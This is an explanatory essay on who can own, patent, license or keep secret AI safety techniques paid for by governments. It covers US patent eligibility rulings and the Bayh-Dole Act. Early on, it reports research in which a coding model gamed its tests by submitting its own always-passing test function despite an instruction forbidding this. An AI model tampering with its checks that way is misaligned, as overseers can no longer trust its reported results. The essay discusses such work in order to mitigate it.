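# Patents, secrecy orders and licences for AI safety techniques paid for by governments

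## What can be owned in a safety technique, and the four choices a funder has

Governments pay for research into making artificial intelligence safer, through bodies such as the National Science Foundation in the United States and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in Britain. Some of that work produces safety techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, or for testing, monitoring or containing it. Patent, copyright and trade secret law partly determine who owns a technique and who may use it, and the terms of the grant determine some of the rest. Few writers have studied patents on AI safety methods directly, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as nuclear energy and genetics, and applies to AI only by analogy.

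### An invented example

Suppose a university group working on a US federal grant finds a new step for training a language model. The step halves how often the model cheats on its tasks and cuts the cost of training by a tenth. The group and both numbers are fictional.

A model "cheats", in the sense used here, when it learns to exploit a gap in the scoring of its work instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many models. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model learned to hand in wrong solutions together with its own version of the testing function, which always reported a pass. The rate of this hack reached 53.6% even when an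 instruction forbade it. Adding a term to the training objective cut the rate to almost zero, and the model kept most of the accuracy it had gained from training.

The invented step is plausible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in counselling and story writing, where no program can check the answer. Instead, a reward model trained on human preferences between pairs of answers gives the score. In the paper's method, Dynalize, a separate language model reads 32 sample answers every five training steps, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one new penalty to a running list. A judge model subtracts 0.5 from an answer's score for each listed habit it finds. Without the penalties, the counselling model came to open about 60% of its replies with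 "Okay", and its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. With them, it finished at 3.80.

### What a patent gives and what it demands

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop other people from using an invention, in exchange for telling the public how it works. Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the holder may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention in the United States, normally until 20 years after the filing date. A patent doesn't give its holder the right to use the invention, so the university group could hold a patent on its training step and still need permission from someone whose older patent covers part of it.

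To get the patent, the group must show that the step is new, has a practical use, and would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The step must also be the kind of thing that patent law accepts. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, list mathematical methods and computer programs among the things that many countries generally refuse to patent, which is a problem for a training method.

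A patent application must also disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. Many patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, and anyone can then read how the step works.

Anyone in the world can read a published patent, but the right to exclude applies only where a national or regional office has granted it. An inventor can start with a single international filing, though each office makes its own decision. A company that trains its models in a country where the group never filed owes the group nothing for doing so. US law goes slightly further for processes, because the holder can also block imports of products made by the patented process. The statute's wording leaves open whether a trained model counts as such a product.

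To enforce a patent, the owner has to notice the infringement and go to court. Infringement of a patent on a training method is hard to notice, because a finished model seldom shows how its developer trained it. Keeping a patent also costs money. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) lists three US maintenance fees for a large organisation, which total $12,600 over the life of one patent at the rates of the time. Small organisations paid half. Owners also pay for lawyers, translations and foreign filings.

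### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright costs nothing and starts as soon as somebody writes the work down. It covers computer code, which most legal systems treat as a literary work, but it protects only the expression, not the idea. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* gives the example of a book that explains a new system for processing food. The author can stop people from copying the text and pictures, but not from processing food that way. Similarly, if copyright is the university group's only protection, a company can read the group's code, understand the training step and write its own program.

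Copyright doesn't protect facts either. *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example. A record of which test answers were cheating and which were honest seems to be much the same kind of material.

Unlike a patent, a trade secret lasts only while the public does not know it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any technical or business information, including methods and code, can be a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner files nothing and pays no fee, and the protection has no fixed end. The protection is narrower than a patent's, however. The owner can act against theft, bribery, espionage and breaches of a duty of confidence,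 but the statute expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery.

If another laboratory works out the training step by itself, a US patent still lets the group stop that laboratory from using it in the United States, but a trade secret does not. The other laboratory may also patent the step. WIPO warns that whoever files first can then stop people who had the idea earlier from using it, although some countries make an exception for those already using it.

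### Four parts, several rights

A safety technique usually consists of several things. The group in the invented example would have at least four to hand over, and no single legal right covers them all.

| Part | In the invented example | Right that may cover it | What outsiders may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The training step, as a sequence of operations | Patent; or trade secret until disclosure | Use it wherever no patent is in force, or discover it independently if it is only a secret |
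| Code | The program that carries out the step | Copyright; trade secret for unpublished source code | Write a different program, unless a patent covers the method |
| Data | The examples of cheating that the group collected | Trade secret; copyright in original text, but not in facts | Collect their own examples |
| Know-how | Which settings work, and which attempts failed | Trade secret, with confidentiality agreements | Find out by trial and error |

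Baldo and colleagues split such a bundle in Dynalize. They published the method in detail and promised to release the code, but they kept private the 10,000 conversation samples behind the counselling experiments. The reward model, which learned from psychologists' judgments, is proprietary. A reader can therefore apply the method to another task straight away but cannot repeat the counselling result exactly. A public funder could easily end up in the same position, because the right to use a patent for free does not include the data or the know-how, and without those the method may work badly.

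### The four choices

The choices below concern the method, since that is the part a patent can cover. The funder does not always make the decision itself. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act generally lets a university keep title to inventions it makes under a federal grant, so an agency influences the decision partly through the conditions it attaches to the grant.

1. *Patent the method and license it to all.* A licence is the owner's permission to use the invention. Here the group obtains a patent and then lets anybody use the step on the same terms, free or for a fee. Patenting something in order to share it may sound pointless, but large AI companies have done something close to it for years. Calvin and Leung report that Microsoft held more US machine-learning patents than anyone else between 2000 and 2015 while also giving away machine-learning code. Their explanation is defensive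 patenting: a company with a big portfolio can countersue, so rivals think twice before suing it.

2. *Patent the method and license it on conditions.* An owner can limit a licence to a purpose, a territory or a period. The group might require users to run certain safety tests, or to share their improvements on the same terms. Conditions can meet resistance. Facebook once tried to add a term to the licence for React, its free programming tool, under which anyone who sued Facebook over patents would lose the right to use it. Developers objected and Facebook dropped the plan.

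3. *Publish the method without a patent.* Once the group posts a full description, the step becomes prior art, meaning the existing knowledge against which examiners judge whether an invention is new. Nobody who files later should get a patent on the same step, though someone might still patent an improvement to it. WIPO calls this defensive publication. AI researchers do it all the time without using the name, simply by putting a paper online.

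4. *Keep the method secret.* The group can treat the step as a trade secret, or the government can force the matter with a secrecy order, which withholds a patent and forbids disclosure. A secret can still have several holders. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, suggest that public funders consider sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards for powerful systems. They name Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible channels. They also concede that this goes against scientific openness, makes a finding harder to check, and will often be the wrong approach.

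A group that keeps a technique secret can still file for a patent or publish later, provided nobody else patents or publishes it first. Publication is irreversible, and in many countries it also prevents the group from getting a patent. Some countries allow inventors a grace period, usually six to twelve months, to file after disclosing.

### Capability spillover

For most safety inventions, a public funder can assume that more users means more safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information because some safety advances give neither much competitive advantage. It predicts that the same will be true of certain advances in AI safety.

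Capability spillover is the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call this "capability externalities" in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Guest and colleagues point out that this technique has made models better at summarising text and also more likely to refuse harmful requests.

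In the invented example, the most obvious spillover is the cost saving, which lets a developer with a fixed budget pay for about 11% more training (1 divided by 0.9). The drop in cheating is a less obvious spillover. A coding model that cheats half as often is a better product, and better products bring in revenue that can pay for the next, larger model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may also hold back capabilities, since developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control, including for automated research.

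How much this matters is uncertain. Guest and colleagues doubt that stray insights from safety work add much to capability, given how many people are already directly trying to build more capable systems. Measurement has not settled the question. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single measure of general capability, which accounts for around 70% of their performance across benchmarks, and found that making models more capable can raise many of the safety scores. This is good evidence that the usual tests don't reliably distinguish safety from capability, but weaker evidence about the reverse effect, in which safety work makes models more capable.

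*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that a safety fund pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a ceiling. That might screen out some proposals, but it would be less effective for the university group, which could learn of its cost saving only after it had done the research and spent the money.

By then the group has a single step that produces an honest model and makes training cheaper, and every developer who uses it gets both effects. A licence can restrict who uses the step and for what, but it cannot separate the two effects. This matters most to a government that thinks its own country is ahead. As Bucknall and colleagues observe, a leading state may not want to share safety work if a rival would gain more capability from it than the leader does. A patent gives such a government only partial control, because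 the application explains the step to everyone, while the right to exclude others applies only in countries where the patent is granted. A developer in a country where the group never filed can read the application, copy the step and cut its own training costs by a tenth.

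## Can a training method be patented? The DeepMind application in Ex parte Desjardins

The university group can license or withhold the training step it invented only if it can get a patent. In the United States, the first obstacle is section 101 of the patent statute, which sets out what kinds of things a patent may cover. A training method qualifies as a process if it is new and useful, but the Supreme Court reads an exception into the section for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Mathematics counts as an abstract idea, and training a neural network is arithmetic on a very long list of numbers.

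Courts apply the exception in two steps, set out in the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in Alice v. CLS Bank. Both steps apply to a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. A judge first decides whether a claim amounts to an abstract idea. For software, this depends mostly on whether the claim improves how a computer works or just uses a computer as a tool. A claim that fails the first step can still pass the second if it adds an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than the idea itself.

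### The DeepMind application

In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied for a US patent on a way to train one model on several tasks in turn. The method addresses a problem that the law firm Cooley's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) calls "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses its knowledge of an earlier task when it learns a new one.

John Squires, the director of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), decided whether such a method is the kind of thing that can be patented. Squires (2025), in *Ex parte Desjardins*, quotes the main claim in full. The claimed method starts with a model that has already learned one task. The computer works out how much each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, matters to that task by approximating a probability distribution over the parameters' possible values. It then trains the model on a second task,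 with a penalty for changing the parameters that matter to the first.

Researchers call one well-known version of this idea elastic weight consolidation. The training minimises

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L₂ is the error on the second task, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the first task, Fᵢ is that parameter's importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Say λ is 2 and two parameters each move by 0.5. If one has an importance of 10 and the other 0.1, the penalties are 2.5 and 0.025. The training therefore makes most of its changes in parameters that the old task hardly needs. DeepMind's claim is wider than this formula, since it covers any penalty term based on the importance measures.

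Squires does not discuss safety, but the method could have a safety use. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and then train it to write code, and the second round of training might make it refuse less often. If refusing counts as the first task, DeepMind's wording seems to cover a method for preserving the refusals.

### Why the office rejected the claim, and why Squires reversed

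In March 2025 a panel of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's internal appeal body, upheld a rejection of all the pending claims as obvious, although one judge disagreed. The panel also added its own ground for rejection, holding that approximating the distribution was a mathematical calculation and that the rest of the claim did not turn that calculation into a practical application. DeepMind asked for a rehearing, and in July the panel refused to change its decision.

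Squires convened a special review panel and threw out the abstract-idea rejection on September 26, 2025. He agreed that the claim contains a mathematical calculation, which DeepMind had not disputed. Under the office's rules, though, a claim containing an abstract idea can still be eligible if, as a whole, it puts the idea to practical use, for instance by improving a technology. DeepMind's application described such improvements. The model keeps its old knowledge while it learns new tasks, and it takes up less storage than a separate model for each task would.

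The claim itself has to reflect the improvement, and describing it elsewhere in the application isn't enough. Squires found the improvement in the claim's words about adjusting the parameters for the second task "while protecting performance" on the first. He considered this a change in how the model itself operates, and so more than a calculation. The main precedent was Enfish v. Microsoft (2016), which concerned a new kind of database table. In that case, a federal appeals court held that software can improve a computer just as hardware can.

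Squires also made a policy argument. The Board's panel had treated machine learning as an "algorithm" plus generic computer parts, and on that reasoning many AI inventions would be unpatentable, however new and well described. Squires thought this would endanger American leadership in AI, and that the rules on novelty, obviousness and adequate description are better ways to screen applications. That may be right, but it is a view about what patent law should do, and judges don't have to share it.

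DeepMind did not come away with a patent. Squires left the obviousness rejection exactly where it was.

In November 2025 the office designated the decision precedential, which makes it binding on the Board. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the manual that examiners follow, with DeepMind's method as an example of an eligible improvement. Kim, a deputy commissioner at the office, told examiners that this did not announce a new practice. *More Than Math*, by the law firm Crowell, calls the designation a "material shift". Crowell's description is probably more useful to applicants, since examiners now have an example of a training method that is eligible.

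### Recentive v. Fox

A court can still invalidate a patent after an examiner approves it. Most US patent appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which is not bound by Squires's rulings. In April 2025, five months before Desjardins, the court decided its first case on whether someone can patent the use of established machine learning on a new kind of data.

Recentive Analytics sued the broadcaster Fox over four patents it owned on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which games. The court's opinion, reprinted in Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), describes a typical claim. A model takes in facts such as venue availability and ticket prices, trains repeatedly on past events, produces a schedule, and updates it when something changes. According to the patents, "any suitable machine learning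 technique" could be used. Recentive conceded that it was not claiming the technique itself, and that every machine-learning model needs training.

Those concessions left little that could be patented. The court found that the patents applied a known tool in a new setting, and it held all four ineligible. Neither the new field of use nor doing a human scheduler's work faster made them eligible. The patents also did not explain how any improvement to the machine learning was achieved.

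In Recentive, the Federal Circuit ruled out only patents that apply generic machine learning to new data "without disclosing improvements to the machine learning models". DeepMind's claim is outside that exclusion because it changes the training itself. However, this is an inference from the reasoning in the two decisions, since Squires does not cite Recentive, and the Federal Circuit has yet to confirm it for a claim like DeepMind's.

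Recentive Analytics asked the Supreme Court to review its case. It argued that much of the invention in machine learning lies in adapting a model to a problem by choosing the data and what the model should weigh, and that the improvement emerges from training and can't always be written out as steps. The argument matters for safety research because a lot of safety work consists of carefully choosing data and scoring rules for an otherwise ordinary training run. Recentive's own patents were a poor test case for the argument because they specified so little. The Supreme Court declined the case on December 8, 2025, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025).

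### Rulings and guidance in 2026

The Federal Circuit has since extended Recentive to training data. In Dental Monitoring v. Align, which the law firm Sterne Kessler analyses, the patents covered software that checks the fit of dental aligners from patients' photographs, using a "deep learning device" trained on more than 1,000 labelled images of teeth. In July 2026 the court held that training on images from the relevant field is a conventional part of machine learning and makes no technological improvement. The patents also listed off-the-shelf networks from Google and Microsoft as suitable devices, which weakened their case. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the court did not announce a general rule against patents on deep learning. The ruling is also nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it.

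Universities have lost in the same way. *Fed. Circ. Won't Revive AI Patent After Alice Invalidation* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that in February the court upheld a finding that an AI patent from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was abstract, a win for Amazon in a case about its Alexa voice assistant. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in changing the law. On November 16 it declined to hear two more cases about patents on computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

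The Patent Office has been moving the other way. *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (Rogitz, 2026) describes an April 30 memorandum in which Squires updated the office's advice on eligibility declarations, which are formal statements of evidence that an applicant can file to persuade an examiner that an invention is eligible. A patent on a training method may now be easier to obtain than to defend, so a funder that counts on licensing one should allow for the chance that a court will invalidate it.

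### The invented step under these rulings

How the university group words its claim could decide the outcome. The table applies the rulings to four possible claims.

| What the group claims | Closest ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to cheat less, by any suitable technique | Recentive v. Fox | Ineligible, because the claim names a goal and no way of reaching it |
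| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the group's labelled examples of cheating | Dental Monitoring v. Align | Probably ineligible |
| The particular operations that make up the new training step | Ex parte Desjardins | Probably eligible at the Patent Office, less certain in court |
| Running a model's answers through a standard classifier and reporting suspected cheating | Dental Monitoring v. Align | Probably ineligible |

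The third claim is the group's best chance. The application should explain how the step reduces cheating and why it makes training cheaper, because Kim tells examiners to disregard an improvement that an application asserts without supporting detail. The cost saving could help. The Federal Circuit gives no credit for speed gained by handing a job to a computer, but this saving comes from a better training method, and Squires counted reduced storage in DeepMind's favour.

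None of these rulings concerns a model's honesty, so it is harder to say whether less cheating is a *technological* improvement. The nearest analogy is computer security. Kim's list of eligible inventions includes two that the Federal Circuit accepted as improvements in computer technology: a method of scanning for viruses, from Finjan v. Blue Coat, and a method of detecting suspicious activity on a network, from SRI v. Cisco. A technique that catches a model tampering with its own tests is fairly similar, provided the claim describes a specific way of catching it.

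Even if its method were eligible for a patent, the group would still have to pass the obviousness test, which held up DeepMind's application. If researchers already knew how to detect this kind of cheating and how to add penalties to training, an examiner could well say that combining the two was obvious.

### What AI developers have patented

The DeepMind application shows that a leading AI developer has tried to patent a training method with a plausible safety use. It does not show that a developer owns a patent on a safety technique, because every claim still stood rejected as obvious after Squires's decision. The patents in the court cases cover television schedules, photographs of teeth and technology that Rensselaer claimed a voice assistant used. These examples do not show how many safety techniques developers have patented, or which ones.

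A search of patent records could easily miss relevant applications. DeepMind's main claim describes parameters, tasks and a penalty term but does not contain the word "safety", so searching patent claims for that word would not find it. A search would also miss recent filings, because the patent office would not have published them yet.

Some developers may not be filing patent applications at all. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, expect the Recentive ruling to make businesses consider trade secrets more seriously. In its petition, Recentive quotes IBM's warning that uncertainty over eligibility would push IBM towards trade secrets and copyright. Companies that want stronger patents have an obvious reason to give such warnings, but turning to secrecy is also a sensible response to the rulings. If developers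 did this with safety techniques, outsiders would learn less about what works.

### Detection, territory and designing around

Even a patent that survived every challenge would be hard to enforce, because a finished model reveals little about its training. If a rival's model started to cheat half as often, the group couldn't tell from the model's answers whether the rival had copied the group's step or fixed the faulty scoring programs that made cheating possible.

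The group also can't simply sue and demand the rival's training logs. As the trial judge in Recentive explained, a US complaint must contain facts from which a court could reasonably infer that the defendant is liable. The group would need those facts, perhaps from a research paper or a former employee, before it could use the court's powers to obtain the logs. Under US patent law, if a product was probably made by a patented process and the patent owner couldn't confirm this despite a reasonable effort, the court presumes it was and the maker has to prove otherwise. This presumption helps the group only if a trained model counts as a product.

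The same uncertainty limits the patent's reach abroad. An American company can run the whole training step in a Canadian data centre without infringing. Importing the finished model into the United States might infringe, because patent law also covers imports of products made by a patented process. But in Bayer v. Housey (2003), a dispute over a drug-screening method, the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers only physical goods, not information. A model's parameters look more like information than goods, so the company could argue that the rule doesn't apply. It could also avoid importing the model by keeping it in Canada and selling its answers over the internet.

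A competitor that trains in the United States can often design around the patent by getting the same benefit from a method the claim does not cover. A court generally finds infringement only when a method includes every element of a claim or a close equivalent. DeepMind's claim requires a penalty based on the importance of each parameter. A developer could leave out the penalty and instead mix examples of the old task into the training data for the new one, which also reduces forgetting and appears to fall outside the claim.

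The detail that makes a claim eligible also makes it easier to avoid. If the university group's claim requires a second model to check every attempt for cheating before the training updates the first model, a rival might avoid the claim by doing the checking with an ordinary program. The group could have claimed checks of any kind, but a claim that broad is more likely to be obvious, and it starts to resemble Recentive's "any suitable" technique.

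### When an AI system finds the technique

In the invented example so far, the researchers thought of the step themselves. They might instead give an AI system a computing budget, ask it for a way to reduce cheating, and get back a finished method.

US law does not let applicants name an AI system as the inventor. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to patent inventions in the name of an AI system called DABUS, and held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in Thaler's British case a year later. The USPTO's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from 2024, requires examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, alone or jointly with people.

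A person can still patent something they invented with AI's help. The test is conception, which means the inventor must have formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and says they may "generate ideas" and still be tools, as long as a human conceived the invention.

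If a researcher works out the training step and has an AI system write the code, the researcher is the inventor. If the researcher asked only for "less cheating" and the system devised every operation, the researcher seems to have had just a goal. Cases in between are difficult. A researcher who reads the system's proposal, sees why it would fail and redesigns it has a good claim to have conceived the redesigned version. A researcher who reads a proposal, understands it fully and changes nothing has the complete idea in mind but got it from the machine, and the guidance does not directly address whether that is enough.

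The office might still grant the patent, because it presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the new guidance rests on the same court decisions as the old and changes only the emphasis, encouraging examiners to be more flexible and to favour granting patents. This leniency would not protect the patent in court. A company accused of infringement could ask for the AI system's logs. If they showed that the system had devised the whole step from a one-line request, the company could argue that no human invented anything.

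This matters to a government funder even if it never wanted a patent. Its statutory rights in research it has paid for apply to a "subject invention", which the Bayh-Dole Act limits to inventions that are, or may be, patentable or protectable in a similar way. If no person conceived the training step, there may be no patent and so no subject invention. The university group could then publish the step or keep it secret, and the agency would have to rely on the other terms of the grant.

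## Who owns a federally funded invention: the Bayh-Dole Act

If the researchers in the hypothetical example worked out the training step themselves, the step is a subject invention, and the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs who owns it. The university usually owns it if it wants the patent and meets a series of deadlines. The agency that paid for the work can require a different arrangement, but it generally has to do so when it signs the grant, before anyone knows what the group will find.

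### What changed in 1980

Before the Act, the federal government generally kept title to the inventions it paid for, even when a university did the research. Thomas Woodson (2026) writes in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* that the government had collected some 28,000 patents by the time the Act passed and had licensed very few of them to companies. C4IP (2025), a coalition that campaigns for strong patent rights, puts the licensed share at under 5%. The theory behind the Act was that a company will seldom pay to turn a laboratory result into a product if competitors can copy it, but a university with a patent can offer the company exclusive rights. Congress therefore let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep title.

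Supporters say the system has since helped launch more than 19,000 startups. That total doesn't show how many would have existed anyway.

The theory also fits a drug better than a training step. A drug may need years of trials before anyone can sell it, so a company has good reason to want exclusivity first. An AI developer could probably add the group's step to its next training run at modest cost, so an exclusive licence would mainly keep others from using it. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) describes a 2018 article in which scholars made a similar complaint about biomedicine, arguing that exclusive licences stop other scientists from using new basic knowledge.

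Under the standard terms, a university that owns the step decides how to license it. The Act doesn't require an exclusive licence, so the university can license the step to everyone for free. The Act's stated aims, in the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* (2012), include free competition "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery".

### From grant to title

An invention counts as a subject invention if the university's researchers conceived it, or first made it work, during a project funded at least partly by the federal government. The Act still applies if the group had the idea for its training step a year before the grant began but first got it working under the grant.

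The statute sets out the steps that follow, and a standard clause in the grant supplies most of the deadlines. The clause appears under *Standard patent rights clauses* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. Suppose the researchers report the training step in writing to the university's patent staff on March 1, 2027. The table gives the latest date for each later step if the university uses all the time it has. It covers two cases, one in which nobody publishes anything and one in which the group has already posted a paper on February 1. US law allows an inventor one year after publishing to apply for a patent, so the paper creates a second deadline.

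| Step | Deadline in the clause | Nothing published | Paper posted February 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the invention to the agency | Two months after the researchers' written report | May 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027 |
| Elect title, meaning choose to keep ownership | Two years after disclosure, or sooner if the agency shortens the period because of a publication | May 1, 2029 | Possibly as early as December 3, 2027 |
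| File a first US patent application | One year after election, or before the year of grace ends, whichever is earlier | May 1, 2030 | February 1, 2028 |
| Follow a provisional application with a full one | Ten months after the provisional | March 1, 2031 | December 1, 2028 |
| File in other countries | Ten months after the first application | March 1, 2031 | December 1, 2028, where a patent is still possible |

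A provisional application is a cheap placeholder that secures an early filing date. The agency can extend most of these deadlines, but not the one-year grace period, which patent law sets. AI researchers tend to post their papers quickly, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic.

The disclosure to the agency must explain how the invention works and mention any paper the researchers have submitted. An agency worried about capability spillover may therefore learn of a technique before the public does, but the clause gives it no power to stop the paper from being published.

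Once the university owns the patent, it must report on how people are using the invention if the agency asks, though not more than once a year, and the agency must keep those reports confidential. The university must also share royalties with the inventors and, after expenses, spend the rest on research or education. The government gets a free licence for its own use and the power to "march in", which means requiring that the invention be licensed to others in certain circumstances.

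If the university misses a deadline, the agency may demand title, and the clause sets no time limit for that demand. A university that discloses the invention but forgets to elect title keeps a free, non-exclusive licence to use it, while one that misses the disclosure deadline can lose that licence too. Agencies may waive the demand, but universities can't count on leniency. Zhang reports that in August 2025 the Commerce Department accused Harvard of breaking the disclosure and election rules, among others, and threatened to take its patents.

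### When the university doesn't want the patent

Universities and companies often decline title to inventions they make with federal funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined inventions reported to 30 agencies between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. According to its report *Technology Transfer* (2026), funding recipients elected title to about 56% of them, declined 21% and were still deciding on 18%. The rest were mostly research tools and biological materials that nobody planned to patent. Recipients cited low commercial potential in 72% of refusals and unpatentability in only 10%.

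Many safety techniques could fall into the first group. A step that made models more honest without making them cheaper might be worth a lot to the public, but a university would struggle to find a company willing to pay for it. (The group's actual step also cuts training costs, so it might do better.)

If the university declines title, the agency can take it or, if the researchers ask, let them keep the invention. The university therefore can't guarantee by itself that the method will stay unpatented. Even if it publishes the method and declines title, the agency could still take title and apply for a US patent during the rest of the one-year grace period. Agencies seem to do this rarely. GAO found that the Department of Energy kept title to less than 1% of the inventions it had funded.

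### The inventor's own claim: Stanford v. Roche

A university can keep title to an invention only if it already has title. The Supreme Court held this in Stanford v. Roche (2011), a dispute over a way of measuring the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, had signed a form in which he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. He then went to Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a technique for copying DNA, and Cetus had him sign a form with the words "do hereby assign".

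The outcome depended on that difference in wording. Holodniy had promised in Stanford's form to transfer his rights later, but Cetus's form transferred them as soon as they existed, so Cetus got his share first. Roche later bought the relevant part of Cetus's business. When Stanford sued Roche for patent infringement, Roche could answer that it co-owned the patents.

Stanford argued that the Act automatically gave it title because federal money had paid for some of the research. Seven justices disagreed, because under US law an invention belongs to its inventor until the inventor signs it away, and Congress would have needed much clearer words to change that. The Act lets a contractor "retain" title, which normally means keeping what one already has. It also defines a subject invention as an "invention of the contractor", which the majority took to mean one that the contractor owns. Two justices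 dissented, partly because the majority's reading could let a researcher's private deal defeat the public's interest in work the public had paid for.

Under the same reading, if a researcher has already signed an invention over to a company, the university may own nothing. If so, there is no subject invention, and the funding agency has no statutory rights in it either.

AI safety research seems quite exposed to this problem, because academics and students often work part-time or for a summer at AI companies. A doctoral student in the university group who had signed a company's "hereby assign" form might have given away a share of the rights to the training step before inventing it. The standard clause now requires universities to have their technical employees agree in writing to assign subject inventions. That helps, but a university could still use the weaker wording, and the requirement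 might not cover a student or visitor who isn't an employee. An agency could ask to see the signed forms before it pays.

### Large companies

Congress left large companies out of the Act in 1980. A Senate aide quoted in *Universities: The Fallen Angels of Bayh-Dole?* said the bill would have had no chance if it had included them. President Reagan later extended the policy to them by executive order, and an inconspicuous amendment to the statute gave the change a firmer legal basis. The standard clause's definition of a contractor now includes businesses of any size.

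A large AI developer with a federal research contract can therefore expect much the same terms as a university, but with a weaker legal guarantee. The U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* still gives the right to elect title only to nonprofits and small businesses, so an agency can probably bargain more with a company the size of Google. Large companies also seem to care less about keeping title. In GAO's data, they declined title to 28% of their inventions, compared with 8% for small companies.

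### Four ways to change the terms

An agency that wants every developer to use a safety technique may not want to depend on the university's goodwill. It has four main ways to set different terms, which vary in whether they would let it require open licensing or take title.

The most direct way for an agency to restrict or remove a university's right to keep title to an invention is a determination of exceptional circumstances. The agency must find that doing so would "better promote the policy and objectives" of the Act. It must send the Commerce Department a written justification within 30 days of making the award. Commerce can object and recommend changes, and the university can appeal.

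The Act's words "restriction or elimination" clearly cover government title, and they seem to cover milder conditions, such as letting the university keep the patent but requiring it to license everyone for free. In June 2021 the Department of Energy issued a milder determination under this provision for its science and energy technologies, to strengthen requirements for manufacturing in the United States. Recipients of its money still own their inventions. A safety programme could issue a similar determination for all its grants at once.

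Safety is not one of the Act's listed aims, so the agency would still need to show that open licensing serves competition, further research or public availability better than ordinary ownership does. I think most readers would find that case easier to make for a training method that developers can adopt without much further investment than for a drug, but no agency appears to have tested it for AI safety.

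The exception for intelligence work is narrower. An authority that conducts foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence can restrict or remove the right to title when this is necessary to protect the security of its activities, and it doesn't have to file anything with Commerce. It could, for example, take title to a method for monitoring the AI systems that its own analysts use. The exception is a poor basis for open licensing, because an agency would have to argue that sharing the invention openly was necessary for security.

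An agency can also avoid the Act. The Act applies to contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, but Congress has given some agencies the power to sign "other transactions", which are none of these. NASA has had this power since 1958, and Woodson reports that some agencies now use it more often. Under these agreements the two sides can negotiate almost any patent terms, including free licences for everyone or government ownership. But the other side has to agree. A university that depends on grants might accept open licensing, while a leading AI company could turn the money down.

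The last route is a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together. This differs from the cooperative agreements that the Act covers. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but does not pay the partner. The government can own what its employees invent, while the partner generally keeps what its staff invent. The partner normally gets an option on an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. An agency could therefore secure open licensing only if the partner gave up that option and agreed to share its own inventions.

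Whichever route the agency takes, it should ask about older patents. Suppose the new training step works only with a scoring method that the university patented before the grant. Under the Act, a grant to a university or small business can't require licences on such an invention unless the head of the agency personally approves the term and signs a written justification. Without that approval, the agency could obtain free use of the new step for everyone, but users might still have to pay for the scoring method.

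### Terms in current federal AI funding

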